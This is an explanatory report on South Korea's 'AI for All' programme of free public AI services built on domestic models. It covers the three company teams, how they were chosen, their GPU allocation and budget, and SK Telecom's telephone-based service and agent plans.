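# South Korea's "AI for All": free public AI services built on domestic models

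## What South Korea will launch on 15 December, and why

AI for All (모두의 AI) is a South Korean government programme that aims to give everyone in the country AI services running on Korean models. Teams led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT have developed three separate services and plan to open them all on 15 December 2026. SK Telecom and KT are telecommunications operators, and Kakao runs the messenger KakaoTalk. The Ministry of Science and ICT, or science ministry, is in charge of the programme under Bae Kyung-hoon, who is both its minister and a deputy prime minister. Some official English pages call the programme "AI for Everyone".

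### The announcement

Bae gave the launch date at a cabinet meeting under President Lee Jae-myung on 1 December. He described a chatbot that would help people with taxes and official certificates and use their location to offer relevant services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bae also promised to link the chatbot to public and private services so that it could do more than converse, and said the government would gradually add its own AI services, according to 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*. Lee told the meeting that the programme must on no account fail. He also said that he did not want it to be entirely free, as reported by 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, and this reopened the question of price two weeks before the launch.

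The ministry confirmed the date and the shared brand on 2 December and said each company was doing a final review of its service. Speaking at an AI hacking competition, Bae again called the services free and said their quality would be on a par with that of global companies (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*, 2026). This was a slightly stronger claim than he had made to the cabinet, where he put the services at almost 90 per cent of the level of paid foreign ones.

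SK Telecom's A.dot All (에이닷올) will take questions by phone call and text message. Kakao's TokTok Baksa (톡톡박사) builds on KakaoTalk, and KT's Ieum Cube (이음큐브) will offer information on housing and shopping and will also work on televisions. The government and the companies considered several names for the shared brand, and all three companies liked "AI for All" best, partly because people already knew it. Every service will show the shared brand on screen next to its own name, so that users recognise the government's policy and can still tell the companies apart, according to 김 (2026), in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*.

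The ministry had earlier considered a more elaborate plan. 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토" [일문일답]* reported that in September Kim Kyung-man, who is in charge of the ministry's AI policy, spoke of a public contest for the name and a common marketplace or point of entry. Even then, Kim expected that people would have to sign up for each service separately, because each team works on its own platform. AI for All is therefore best understood as a shared name for three competing products.

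### How such a service is put together

Each service is built on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Developers can build many different applications on such a model, which answers questions using patterns it learned in training. A company could make a chatbot by adding a text box to one model, but the three teams are building systems with more parts.

The first addition is a router, which picks a model to handle each request. Models differ in their strengths and computing needs, so sending every request to the same one either lowers quality or wastes money. KT planned in September to divide the work among five Korean models. Its main model would take most questions, another would deal with very long texts, and others would handle sound, images or public services, as KT's Lee Jin-hyung explained to 서 (2026), in *KT "'모두의 AI'로 검색·쇼핑·공공 연결…국산 AI 5종 최적 활용"*. KT's design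 also includes a safeguard model and one that converts between speech and text. SK Telecom was testing a mix of about three models and found that the best choice varied with the type of service, according to Han and Shin (2026), in *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation to Simultaneously Launch 'AI for Everyone' Service*.

Search can supply facts newer than a model's training data. Without them, the model may still produce a fluent answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, the usual method, the service looks up relevant documents or database entries and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Lee Geon-soo, who heads Daum, the search portal in KT's team, told Han and Shin that a service must not recommend flats that do not exist. He argued that Korean property, shopping and fashion sites hold live data that even Google lacks in full. Retrieval makes recommending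 a nonexistent flat less likely, but the model can still misread the results, and the listing itself may be wrong.

Together, these parts make a chatbot with up-to-date information. An agent also acts for the user, so it needs connections to outside systems. These connections, called APIs, let one computer system send requests to another. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools, and KT says it is working on a deeper version of its own.

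A user of KT's service might ask what support she can claim after the birth of a child. The router passes the question to a suitable model, search fetches the current rules, and the model explains them. If the responsible office has opened its system to outside software, the agent can then file the application or obtain the document she needs. Otherwise the agent has to stop there, and she must finish in the government's own app. Lee Jin-hyung described this limit to 서 and said KT was discussing with the government how to get around it. A better model would not remove the limit because, at least for public services, what an agent can do depends on how many government systems accept its requests, and the companies cannot decide that alone.

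### The timetable

The science ministry published its plan on 13 July. It would choose companies through an open call, start a trial (beta) service in late September, and launch a general chatbot and an agent for public services by the end of the year, according to Koh (2026), in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, on the government's website Korea.net. The same day, Bae told a national budget meeting that the whole population would be able to use AI agents from 2027, according to 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*.

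When the ministry selected the three teams on 28 August, Kakao was planning its beta for September, according to *Kakao and LG Corp. Selected for 'AI for Everyone' Initiative* (Han, 2026). At the project's opening event on 4 September, Kakao instead spoke of mid-October, and SK Telecom of October, after the Chuseok holiday. KT thought it could have basic functions ready in late September or early October but had not settled the schedule with the government. Kim Kyung-man told reporters that the trial would at first be closed, with a limited group of testers, because a new service required caution over safety and personal information. The companies' business plans had already set the official launch for December, and it is still planned for that month.

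KT's team met on 12 October to review its progress. Lee Geon-soo of Daum said the partners had done well to reach the beta so quickly, and KT said its first version would concentrate on answering questions on topics such as the weather, shares, people and entertainment, according to 안 (2026), in *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도*. The trial never seems to have opened widely. On 1 December the testers were still people connected with the services, 송 reported, so the companies have little experience of how outsiders will use them.

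What the agents will be able to do on the first day is less certain, but the evidence suggests that the service will launch mainly as a question-answering tool, with most of the agent functions arriving during 2027. An agent for public services was due in 2026 under the July plan. Bae still mentioned agent functions in his December report, but said that development would proceed in stages and that the completed form might come at the end of 2027. *南韓推全民免費公共AI 串聯行政服務搶攻數位轉型* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, gives a more definite sequence, with a basic chatbot first and then agents in 2027 that can book tickets on the KTX high-speed trains and complete administrative procedures. KT has told would-be partners that they are too late for December and can join in stages from February or March.

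### The government's reasons

Officials have given several reasons for the programme, and they do not all call for the same product.

In July, Bae gave equal access as the first reason. He said people should learn AI as they learn Hangul (the Korean alphabet) and arithmetic, and should be able to use it without worrying about the cost. According to *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026), about 23 million people in South Korea use generative AI, and only about 2 million of them pay for it. The government therefore mainly had in mind the roughly 21 million who use free versions. On this count, more than half of the population of about 51 million do not use generative AI, and a better free chatbot will not necessarily reach them. SK Telecom's telephone service addresses that group more directly, since it is meant for people who find apps and websites difficult.

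The government also objects to the terms of foreign AI services. Free versions have strict usage limits, and foreign companies can raise subscription prices or end a service unilaterally. Koh cited both problems as reasons for the programme and described the Korean service as having no usage limits. That promise may be hard to keep, since KT's Lee Jin-hyung has conceded that the company might have to slow the service, as its global competitors do, if demand exceeds the capacity of both the state's chips and KT's own reserve. The complaint about unilateral changes is stronger, because a Korean supplier would answer to Korean regulators and, for now, to a ministry that pays much of the bill.

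Lee himself has argued for national control of data. "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us," he told the cabinet on 1 December, citing a breach involving Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. AsiaOne gives no details of the breach, so it is hard to judge how relevant it is to what ordinary people type into a chatbot. The argument is also industrial, because usage records help developers improve their models, and foreign developers get that benefit when Koreans use foreign services. Lee told the same meeting that the more people used AI for All, the cleverer it would become. This national control does not extend to the hardware, since the state is supplying the teams with chips from the American company Nvidia.

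The last reason is the fear of losing access to foreign models altogether, and the government could point to a recent case. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July ("The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", Lawfare, October 2026). Seoul was worried about one of them, Mythos, which can find weaknesses in software and plan ways to break in at the level of an expert. Defenders of banks and power grids want such a tool because attackers may have one too. In mid-July Korean reporting still described the lifting of the controls as limited.

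Lee concluded at a briefing on 16 July that South Korea should prepare on the assumption that its access to Mythos would be cut. He said someone else may be guarding the country's front gate, and may one day take offence, throw it open and leave (서, 2026, *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"*). Bae expected the pressure to grow. He said on 20 July that the United States had moved from open models towards closed ones, that China might follow, and that governments would want more control over the most capable systems. "They're almost like nuclear weapons," he said (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*).

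The most direct response to the June order was a separate project, in which the ministry plans to train existing Korean models on security data and begin using them in the public sector before the end of 2026. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) traced this plan to the American clampdown. In October, after a series of data leaks at banks and public bodies, Lee asked for faster work on AI for cyber security, according to *李 "금융권 해킹, 피해 최소화에 필요 인력 자원 신속·집중 투입"* (문, 2026).

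AI for All is less closely connected to the events of June. It was one of Lee's main campaign promises, so the idea predates the American order, although the ministry's plan came less than two weeks after the two models became available again. The three services also could not replace what South Korea lost for those weeks. Bae has said that a Mythos-class model would require about 10,000 advanced chips, compared with the several hundred that the state now provides to each Korean developer. AI for All could keep an everyday assistant available if foreign chatbots became more expensive or disappeared, and give Korean models many users in the meantime.

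Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief policy adviser, bases the case mainly on the second of these. He wrote on 21 July that AI does not improve by itself once somebody has bought it. In his account, the state organises a market, carries the risk of the early stage and withdraws once the market can sustain itself (최, 2026, *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*). Lee also hopes that a multilingual version could draw middle-ranking countries into a partnership that depends on neither the United States nor China.

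### The case against another chatbot

None of this gives an individual user much reason to switch. Millions of Koreans already use capable foreign chatbots for free, and a state-backed service that did the same things slightly less well would spend public money on a duplicate. Bae said at the opening event that AI for All would fail unless it differed from foreign AI and made citizens say "Wow", as Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon* (2026) reports. Lee Jin-hyung of KT said there that general search and conversation would not be enough to win back people used to ChatGPT, and Kim Se-woong of Kakao admitted that it would be difficult for now to beat the big American companies on performance alone.

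Bae answered the objection at a cabinet meeting on 1 December. He agreed that another free version of the same thing would have no merit, but said the advantage of AI for All was that people could use a service close to the paid versions without paying. That would be a real gain for the 21 million people who now rely on free versions, provided the services are as good as he says and stay free. Users can't check the quality until after the launch, and the president questioned at the same meeting whether the services would stay free.

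The companies put more weight on a different reply. Kim Se-woong argued that Korean services could do what foreign AI cannot if the state connected enough data and systems in finance, health care and public administration, where the government controls access. A Korea University researcher cited by 吳 takes a similar view and counts the direct link to government and the security of personal data among the natural strengths of a public service. This seems the better answer in the long run, because foreign companies can improve a free chatbot whenever they like but cannot open a Korean ministry's computer systems. However, most of those connections will not exist on 15 December, and until they do, AI for All has to compete as a chatbot.

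## How the three company teams were chosen, equipped and funded

The science ministry held a competition in the summer of 2026 to choose company teams to build the three services. It is supplying the winners with chips this year and plans to pay running costs from 2027.

### The terms of the call

The ministry and the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), the public body that works with the teams on delivery and safeguards, explained the rules to would-be applicants in Seoul on 21 July. The service had to be free to the public and run mainly on domestic models, meaning foundation models developed by Korean companies. 박 (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* that at least 80 per cent had to be domestic and that a higher share would earn more marks. Applicants could use a foreign model only where no Korean one could replace it, and then no more than necessary.

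At least half of the mix also had to consist of models that met the standard of the national foundation model project, a separate state competition to develop Korean models. Korean models from a company other than the applicant had to make up at least 30 per cent, and foreign models could make up at most 20 per cent, according to 서 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*. The 30 per cent rule gave applicants a strong reason to form teams, because even a company with a good model of its own needed another company's.

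서 describes these percentages as shares of the models in a service. A service with four Korean models and one foreign model would then be 80 per cent domestic, even if the foreign model answered half of all the questions. Counting answers instead would be stricter and closer to what most people would understand by a Korean service.

The July promise of no usage limits raises the cost, because an operator that cannot charge for heavy use or cap it has to keep adding chips as demand grows.

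### Six applicants, three winners

The ministry wanted one to three winners. In July 박 reported that ten consortia were expected to take part. A consortium is a group of companies and institutions that apply together under one lead company. When the call closed on 18 August, the ministry had six applications.

The three losing bids came from ESTsoft, Genon and MKD. ESTsoft, which makes AI search tools and chatbots, applied with partners including the cloud company Megazone, Polaris Office and the Korea Productivity Center. Genon and MKD applied alone. Genon based its bid on a portal for AI agents that it had run since May, and MKD was developing its own model and a platform called Keural.

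*이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참* (서, 2026) reported on the afternoon of the deadline that Naver Cloud, which had looked like a strong candidate, was not taking part. It also reported that LG Uplus, the third mobile operator, was leading its own team, built around LG AI Research, but by the evening the ministry's list showed both LG companies in Kakao's team. This helped Kakao a good deal, because the government had turned it down for the national foundation model project and it now had a partner that was still competing there.

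The selection took ten days. The ministry checked the documents, then held a written round and a round of presentations. 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 공모에 SKT·카카오·KT 등 6개 사업자 출사표* (2026) describes the written round as a test of suitability. In that round, the assessors looked at how competitive each team's models and service were, and at its plans for running the infrastructure and using the GPUs, the chips on which AI models run. For the presentations, each team showed a video of a prototype. The assessors judged how convenient the service would be and the team's plans for attracting users, quality, safety and helping the wider Korean AI industry, according to 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시 [상보]*.

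If the written round only decided which companies advanced, the ranking came mainly from the presentations. That would have favoured companies that already had a large audience. KakaoTalk has about 48 million users, and Genon and MKD probably could not have matched that in a plan for attracting the public. The assessors also had to rely largely on promises, since a video cannot show how a service handles a million people at once.

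On 28 August the ministry named SK Telecom, Kakao and KT as the winners. It withheld the scores and ranks, saying the participating companies had asked it to. The ranks determined how many publicly funded chips each team would get, so the public could not tell from the announcement which company would get the most.

### What 512 chips can serve

The ministry is supplying 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 2026. According to 안, the first-ranked team gets 256 and the other two get 128 each. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) also gives 512 as the total for the three operators. A month later, *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색* (서, 2026) reported that each consortium would receive 512, or 1,536 in all. This looks like a mistake, because the August reports follow the ministry's announcement and their three shares add up to 512. Reports of the call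 also gave 512, before it was known whether one team or three would win, which suggests a common pool.

In an earlier call for users of state-owned chips, the ministry offered 2,040 B200s to companies, universities and research institutes. Companies could use them for 5 to 10 per cent of the market price, according to asiae.co.kr's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. If the chips for AI for All come from that stock, they would make up a quarter of it.

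The 512 GPUs amount to roughly one for every 100,000 residents. Each can serve many people, because most residents probably won't use the services on any given day, and those who do will probably need a GPU for only a few seconds at a time.

A more useful estimate depends on how much work one B200 can do. A benchmark for another model would be a poor guide, because the chip's speed varies widely with the size of the model, the length of the text and how quickly each user expects a reply. Gong Jin-ho, who heads the ministry's AI policy planning division, gave its own planning figure in September, saying that about 2,000 B200s could handle around 10 million daily users, as 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* reported. That is about 5,000 daily users per GPU. The table applies this ratio to each allocation and assumes that every user asks ten questions a day.

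| Allocation | B200 GPUs | Daily users | Questions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-ranked team | 256 | 1.28 million | 12.8 million |
| Each of the other two teams | 128 | 0.64 million | 6.4 million |
| All three teams, 2026 | 512 | 2.56 million | 25.6 million |
| Ministry's plan for 2027 | about 2,000 | 10 million | 100 million |

On these assumptions, each GPU handles 50,000 questions a day. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an average answer is 500 tokens long, the GPU has to generate 25 million tokens a day, or about 290 a second. At busy times, with three times the average load, that would rise to about 870 a second.

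Longer answers would quickly use up this capacity. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning, which the user may not see, before they reply. If this reasoning brought the average to 5,000 tokens per question, the same total output would cover only 2.56 million questions a day, or one for each daily user. The chips also have to process the question itself and any documents fetched by the search. Without knowing what Gong assumed about all this, readers cannot tell whether 5,000 users per GPU is cautious or optimistic. Gong gave the figure while arguing that the budget was sufficient.

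Even if the ratio is right, the state's chips could serve only 2.56 million people a day, or 5 per cent of the population. They would run short if more than one in nine of the country's 23 million generative AI users tried the services on the same day. Kakao may have the biggest problem because its service will be part of an app that most of the country already has. With 128 GPUs it could serve little more than 1 per cent of KakaoTalk's users each day, and with 256 just under 3 per cent.

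The companies can add their own chips. At the ministry's ratio, every 100 extra B200s, or the equivalent in other chips, would support another 500,000 daily users. The three teams would need almost 1,500 more B200s to reach 10 million daily users before the 2027 funding arrives. They have some resources to draw on, since KT has mentioned a reserve, SK Telecom has AI data centres, and the Korean chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI belong to KT's and Kakao's teams respectively. Reports of the August announcement don't quantify these resources, so the table is best read as a minimum.

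The ministry divided the chips according to the assessors' ranking, before any of the services had users, and this may also cause problems. If a team with 128 GPUs has the most popular service, it could run out of capacity while the first-ranked team has spare chips, unless the ministry moves some.

### The money for 2027

The state will start contributing to running costs only in 2027, so the companies apparently have to cover any costs in the second half of December that the free chips do not. The government proposed 250 billion won for AI for All in its 2027 budget, which the cabinet approved on 1 September. That sum includes rent for about 2,000 B200s, roughly four times as many as the teams are getting this year.

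The ministry proposed to spend 9.42 trillion won on AI in 2027, 84 per cent more than in 2026. AI for All accounts for less than 3 per cent of that. The ministry set aside 3.85 trillion won, about fifteen times as much as for AI for All, for 10,000 next-generation Nvidia chips, which it wants for a separate project to build a stronger Korean model.

Divided among 10 million daily users, 250 billion won is 25,000 won per person a year, or about 2,100 won a month. This is a planning figure, not a measured cost. The cost per user will be higher if fewer people use the services, because the state will have rented the chips regardless.

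The budget ministry counted 250 billion won for helping the whole population use AI services as part of the "citizen participation budget", a scheme that dates from 2018. The proposal for 2027 raised the scheme's total to a record 301 billion won, from 13.7 billion in 2026, according to 손 (2026), in *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억*. Without the AI money, the 2027 total would be 51 billion won.

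The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, the same day the science ministry confirmed the launch date. The ministry's AI spending stayed at 9.4 trillion won (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). Its total budget came to 29.73 trillion won (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*), about 80 billion won more than the government had requested. AI for All has therefore probably kept most or all of its 250 billion won. The exact amount is unclear from these totals because legislators could have moved money between projects, and a change of a few tens of billions of won would not show in the rounded figures.

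The National Assembly Budget Office listed AI for All as similar to two other state projects, a planned AI platform for civil petitions and an AI assistant for citizens that the interior ministry runs with Naver and Kakao. *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진* (서, 2026) reported that the office also found the planned agent for public services closely resembled the work of a new unit inside the science ministry, which hires its own developers to build AI services. The opposition demanded that the Assembly cancel the 6.8 billion won meant for that unit but did not target AI for All. Kim Jang-gyeom, an opposition legislator, argued that the government was already working with private companies on the same things. This is more or less an argument for AI for All if the state has to choose between it and the unit.

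### Can the state withdraw?

The budget covers one year. Kim Yong-beom, the presidential adviser who wants the state to carry only the early risk, argued in his July post that nobody moves first if the state leaves everything to the market, so the state should help the market over the threshold it cannot cross alone and withdraw once the market works. Companies would still make and sell AI, while the state would bring together the conditions they need and open "locked doors". The examples 최 reports are opening public data to companies and introducing AI agents into public services.

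This makes sense for the connections between the services and the government. A company has little reason to build an agent for a public system that is still closed, and the office that runs the system has little reason to open it until people use the agent. Public money and political pressure can get both sides to start. Maintaining a connection costs much less than building it, and once it exists, companies can compete over how to use it.

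Running costs, by contrast, continue after the service is established. Every answer takes computing time, so the bill grows with use. If the state stopped paying when the services had 10 million daily users, the three companies would together have to find roughly 250 billion won a year. On 26 November, 최 and 윤 (2026) wrote in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* that one of the remaining tasks was to find a business model that could keep the services free after state support ends. Cheaper computing would reduce the bill, but agents may raise it again, since booking a train or filing an application usually takes a model many more steps than answering a question.

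The companies could earn commissions on the shopping, bookings and payments they want their agents to handle. A good assistant might also keep customers loyal to a phone network or a messenger. Most of the agent functions will not arrive until 2027, so the companies will be serving users long before they have much to sell them. They could also charge users, an option the president has reopened.

It will also be hard to tell when the market works. The state has fixed the price at zero and pays much of the bill, so there is no way to see whether customers would pay enough to cover the costs. Even 10 million daily users would show only that people like a free assistant. Kim Dong-hwan, head of the AI company 42Maru, proposed judging the AI budget as a whole by how many companies have grown through AI and how much economic value they have created. That seems a better test of Kim Yong-beom's idea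 than user numbers.

The programme could hurt some Korean companies. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 after the budget vote that the state could take business from private companies if it developed its own AI services for the public. Ko wants public bodies to buy commercial Korean services instead, so that start-ups can build a sales record. AI for All follows this advice in part, because private companies build and run the services. But a start-up outside the three teams will have to compete with three free Korean assistants if it wants to charge for its own. Park Ji-hwan, head of the company ThinkforBL, warned more generally against concentrating the AI budget, and the outcome of the August selection fits that concern.

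Kim Yong-beom's case also contains a tension, because he defends the programme partly as protection against dependence on foreign suppliers. If he is right, the government could hardly let the services close just because they had failed to make money. It could more realistically withdraw by ceasing to rent chips for everybody and becoming a customer, paying for the public-service functions it wants while the companies finance the rest. So far its commitment is growing, from 512 GPUs this year to about 2,000 GPUs plus other running costs in 2027.

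## SK Telecom's service, used by telephone and text message

SK Telecom is designing A.dot All partly for people who find apps difficult, especially older people. They will be able to call or text a set number without installing anything. The service will also be available through an app and a website. The company already runs an AI assistant called A. (pronounced "A dot"), which has about 10 million monthly users, according to *SKT, 정부 '모두의AI' 사업 참여…2250만 통신 회선 기반 확산* (서, 2026).

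### Reaching the AI by telephone

When someone calls the service's number, the AI will answer and handle the request itself. Kim Ji-hoon, who heads SK Telecom's AI business, described this "appless" use to 서 (2026), in *[모두의 AI②] SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부"*. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a model generates a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. SK Telecom will use its own model, A.X K2, alongside other Korean models for this.

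A telephone call is harder to handle than a typed question. If the software mishears a name or a date, the model answers the wrong question. The caller cannot reread a spoken list of ten clinics, and has to wait in silence if the model reasons for half a minute. The service will probably have to keep its spoken answers short and repeat important details back. Text messages avoid most of these problems and give the user a written answer to keep.

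SK Telecom had about 22.5 million mobile lines in June 2026, so it can promote the service to much of the country through phones its customers already use. Telephone access alone won't distinguish the service for long, because LG Uplus is preparing a telephone service for Kakao's team. Although the programme is for the whole population, SK Telecom does not say in its published plans what a call will cost or whether customers of other operators can call on the same terms.

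### Obtaining a certificate

SK Telecom's most concrete promise is that A.dot All will obtain 83 types of official certificate. The company plans to do this by connecting the service to Government24, the state's online portal for certificates and applications, and to PASS, an identity check that South Korea's mobile operators provide.

Suppose a bank asks a customer for a resident registration certificate, which lists the members of a household and their address. The customer tells A.dot All what he needs. The service identifies the document and asks him to approve the request, since SK Telecom wants users to confirm an action before the AI carries it out. He proves his identity through PASS, typically by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint on his phone. The service then requests the certificate from Government24 and passes it on to him. SK Telecom has announced the connections but not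 the exact sequence, so the details may differ.

This should be easy for smartphone users, who could also get the certificate directly from Government24. The service saves them from having to find the right page and form. People who avoid apps would gain more, but the process is harder for them because PASS normally runs as an app. Mobile operators can also check identity with a texted code, but it is unclear whether A.dot All will offer this for certificates. People who avoid apps also need a way to receive the document, which a voice call cannot deliver. The service could text them a link, but they would still have to open it and perhaps print the file.

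SK Telecom has said only that people who phone or text will be able to complete some tasks, according to 박 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] "증명서 떼고 병원 예약"...SKT, 국민 AI 서비스 10월 공개*. Getting a certificate may therefore require the app at first.

Neither the company nor the ministry has published a list of the certificates that will be available on 15 December. SK Telecom has named only one of the 83, the resident registration certificate, which it gave as an example. On 26 November, 최 and 윤 described the whole function as still in development. Six days later, 박 (2026) listed it among the service's features in *“유료 AI 성능의 90%”…‘모두의 AI’ 살펴보니*, again with the figure of 83. That figure has not changed since August, so it is probably the target rather than a count of certificates that already work.

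Persona AI, a partner of SK Telecom, is building an agent that explains public-service procedures such as registering a new address or applying for housing support. The agent will give the basis for each answer and the date the information was correct, then take the user through an identity check to the application (박, 2026, *SKT, '모두의 AI' 컨소시엄 출범…의료·돌봄·교육 등 8개 특화 서비스 개발*). The date is useful because benefit rules change and an old answer can look like a current one. Like KT, SK Telecom needs access to government systems for this, and it was still discussing the connections with the government in September.

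### Calls to restaurants and public offices

Many restaurants and some public offices have no system that outside software can use, so SK Telecom has the AI phone them. Yoon Hyun-sang, who is in charge of planning for A., explained the procedure at a seminar on 14 October (김, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*).

The user asks for a table, and the AI suggests restaurants. Once she chooses one, the AI calls it from her own number, tells the owner that it is an AI agent acting for her, and gives the time and party size. It can also ask about parking, a private room or whether she may bring her dog. Yoon said that a phone call could cover whatever the user cared about, while a direct connection to a booking company could handle only what that company's system supported.

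SK Telecom has also built a prototype with Goodoc, a hospital-booking company. When a user looks for a hospital open at night, the AI calls it to ask how many people are waiting, which an online search would rarely show. The company also suggests personal uses, such as telling a user's family that she will be home late and asking whether they need anything.

On these calls, the AI might mishear "seven" over the noise of a kitchen, or the restaurant owner might hang up on a machine. If the owner offers a table at eight instead, the AI must either decide for the user or end the call and ask her. A spoken booking may also leave no written record. If the AI books the wrong day, the restaurant, which will have the user's number, will hold a table for her and she will not come.

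In *SKT AI CIC장 "모두의 AI, 대화 아닌 '완료된 일'로 평가돼야"*, 안 (2026) reports that Yoo Kyung-sang, the head of SK Telecom's AI division, wants to judge AI for All by completed tasks instead of conversations, because small errors can build up as an agent plans, searches, uses tools and acts. For example, an agent that gets each of five steps right 95 per cent of the time will complete the whole task only about 77 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent and it cannot correct them. Kim Ji-hoon also prefers this measure, along with whether people come back within a week. Task completion is a demanding measure, and the public would learn more from it than from user numbers if the results were published after the launch.

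Calls about a customer's personal affairs are more difficult. In November SK Telecom, KT, LG Uplus and the internet company Naver restricted calls to their own centres from AI agents such as Pickle, an app that phones customer centres for its users. The companies say they cannot check whether the customer authorised the agent, or what they authorised it to do. Some agents have also repeated questions and kept other customers waiting, according to *"고객님, AI세요?"⋯통신사, AI에이전트 전화에 어떻게 대응하나* (안, 2026). Staff may still answer an agent's general questions, but they ring the customer directly if the matter requires an identity check.

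A public office could reasonably take the same position. It might tell A.dot All its opening hours or which papers to bring, but it would probably refuse to discuss a resident's benefit claim with a machine. Calling from the user's own number does not solve this, because the number identifies a telephone line, not what its owner has agreed to. AI agents do not yet have an accepted equivalent of the letter of authority and identity card that a human representative can show. Until they do, the outbound calls will be most useful for bookings and simple enquiries.

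### Health functions and partners

SK Telecom plans to bring together users' scattered check-up results, treatment records and prescriptions, and explain them in plain language. The service would remind users when they need a repeat test. If they described their symptoms, it would look for a nearby clinic and help them book an appointment. Goodoc is responsible for finding hospitals that can see patients the same day and handling bookings. Another partner, Sounderble Health, provides health advice that medical staff have checked.

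Booking carries less risk because a patient can easily see whether she has an appointment, whereas she may not notice if the AI misreads a test result or wrongly reassures her about a symptom. Checking by medical staff helps most with general advice prepared in advance, and is harder to apply to answers that a model writes on the spot from one person's records. Using those records also raises privacy questions. SK Telecom was still preparing the health functions on 2 December.

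The company counts 31 participants. The consortium has 20 members, including SK Telecom itself, and another 11 companies, including Hana Bank, NH NongHyup Bank and Tmoney Mobility, have signed separate cooperation agreements. Consortium members Shinhan Card and Hana Card are to provide payment within a conversation. Other members will help small businesses answer customers and deal with their taxes.

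The number of partners is a poor guide to what users will get. Hashed Ventures, which is a consortium member, and Altos Ventures, which has a separate agreement, are investment firms. Other partners supply technology that users will never see. A support centre for older people who live alone may matter more than most of the other partners, because it could introduce A.dot All to people who would never look for an AI service.

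### What is due in December and what comes later

In September Kim Ji-hoon said SK Telecom had to have a chatbot, a public-service assistant and a few working agent functions ready by the end of the year. According to *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비…NIPA "안전조치 강화"* (이, 2026), NIPA's more recent plan is more modest and leaves agents such as KTX booking and benefit alerts until 2027.

| Function | Latest reported position | When to expect it |
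|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Final checks on 2 December | 15 December |
| Access by telephone and text | Final checks on 2 December | 15 December |
| Certificates through Government24 | In development on 26 November | Perhaps 15 December, with no published list |
| Calls made by the AI | Planned on 26 November | Perhaps a limited version in December |
| Health records and hospital booking | In preparation on 2 December | No firm date |
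| KTX booking and benefit alerts | Planned by NIPA | 2027 |
| Specialised agents in other fields | Planned | From 2027 |

The testing schedule is another reason for caution about the agent functions. The closed trial began on 16 October (유, 2026, *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*). Two days earlier, the calling function was still in development, and SK Telecom was investigating problems with identity checks, security and payments. Kim had said the trial would focus on whether certain important answers were good enough. Yoon openly preferred to launch quickly and improve the service in response to customers, because the big foreign companies were moving so fast. That approach is sensible for a chatbot, but a mistaken booking or application also affects people outside the conversation.

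The 2027 functions also depend on other organisations. *소비자는 편한데, 기업은 난색···'AI 에이전트'에 빗장거는 이유* (유, 2026) reports that Korail, the state railway company, recently blocked Pickle and other automated programs from its ticketing system. AI for All has government backing and may get an official connection, but NIPA will need Korail's cooperation before A.dot All can sell train tickets.

### A survey of SK Telecom's own customers

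In November SK Telecom published a survey of 1,064 of its subscribers, in which 84.6 per cent said they were willing to use the service after the launch (홍, 2026, *SKT '모두의AI' 기대감 높다...가입자 10명 중 8명 "이용 의향"*). Only 24.3 per cent actively wanted to try it, while 60.3 per cent said they would use it if they had the chance.

Accuracy and quality mattered most to 31.8 per cent of respondents, and convenience and connections to other services to 30.6 per cent. Everyday uses such as shopping, entertainment and travel were the most popular at 31.1 per cent, ahead of public administration at 23.6 per cent and care and health at 20 per cent. Respondents in their fifties showed relatively high interest in public administration, which fits the company's emphasis on certificates.

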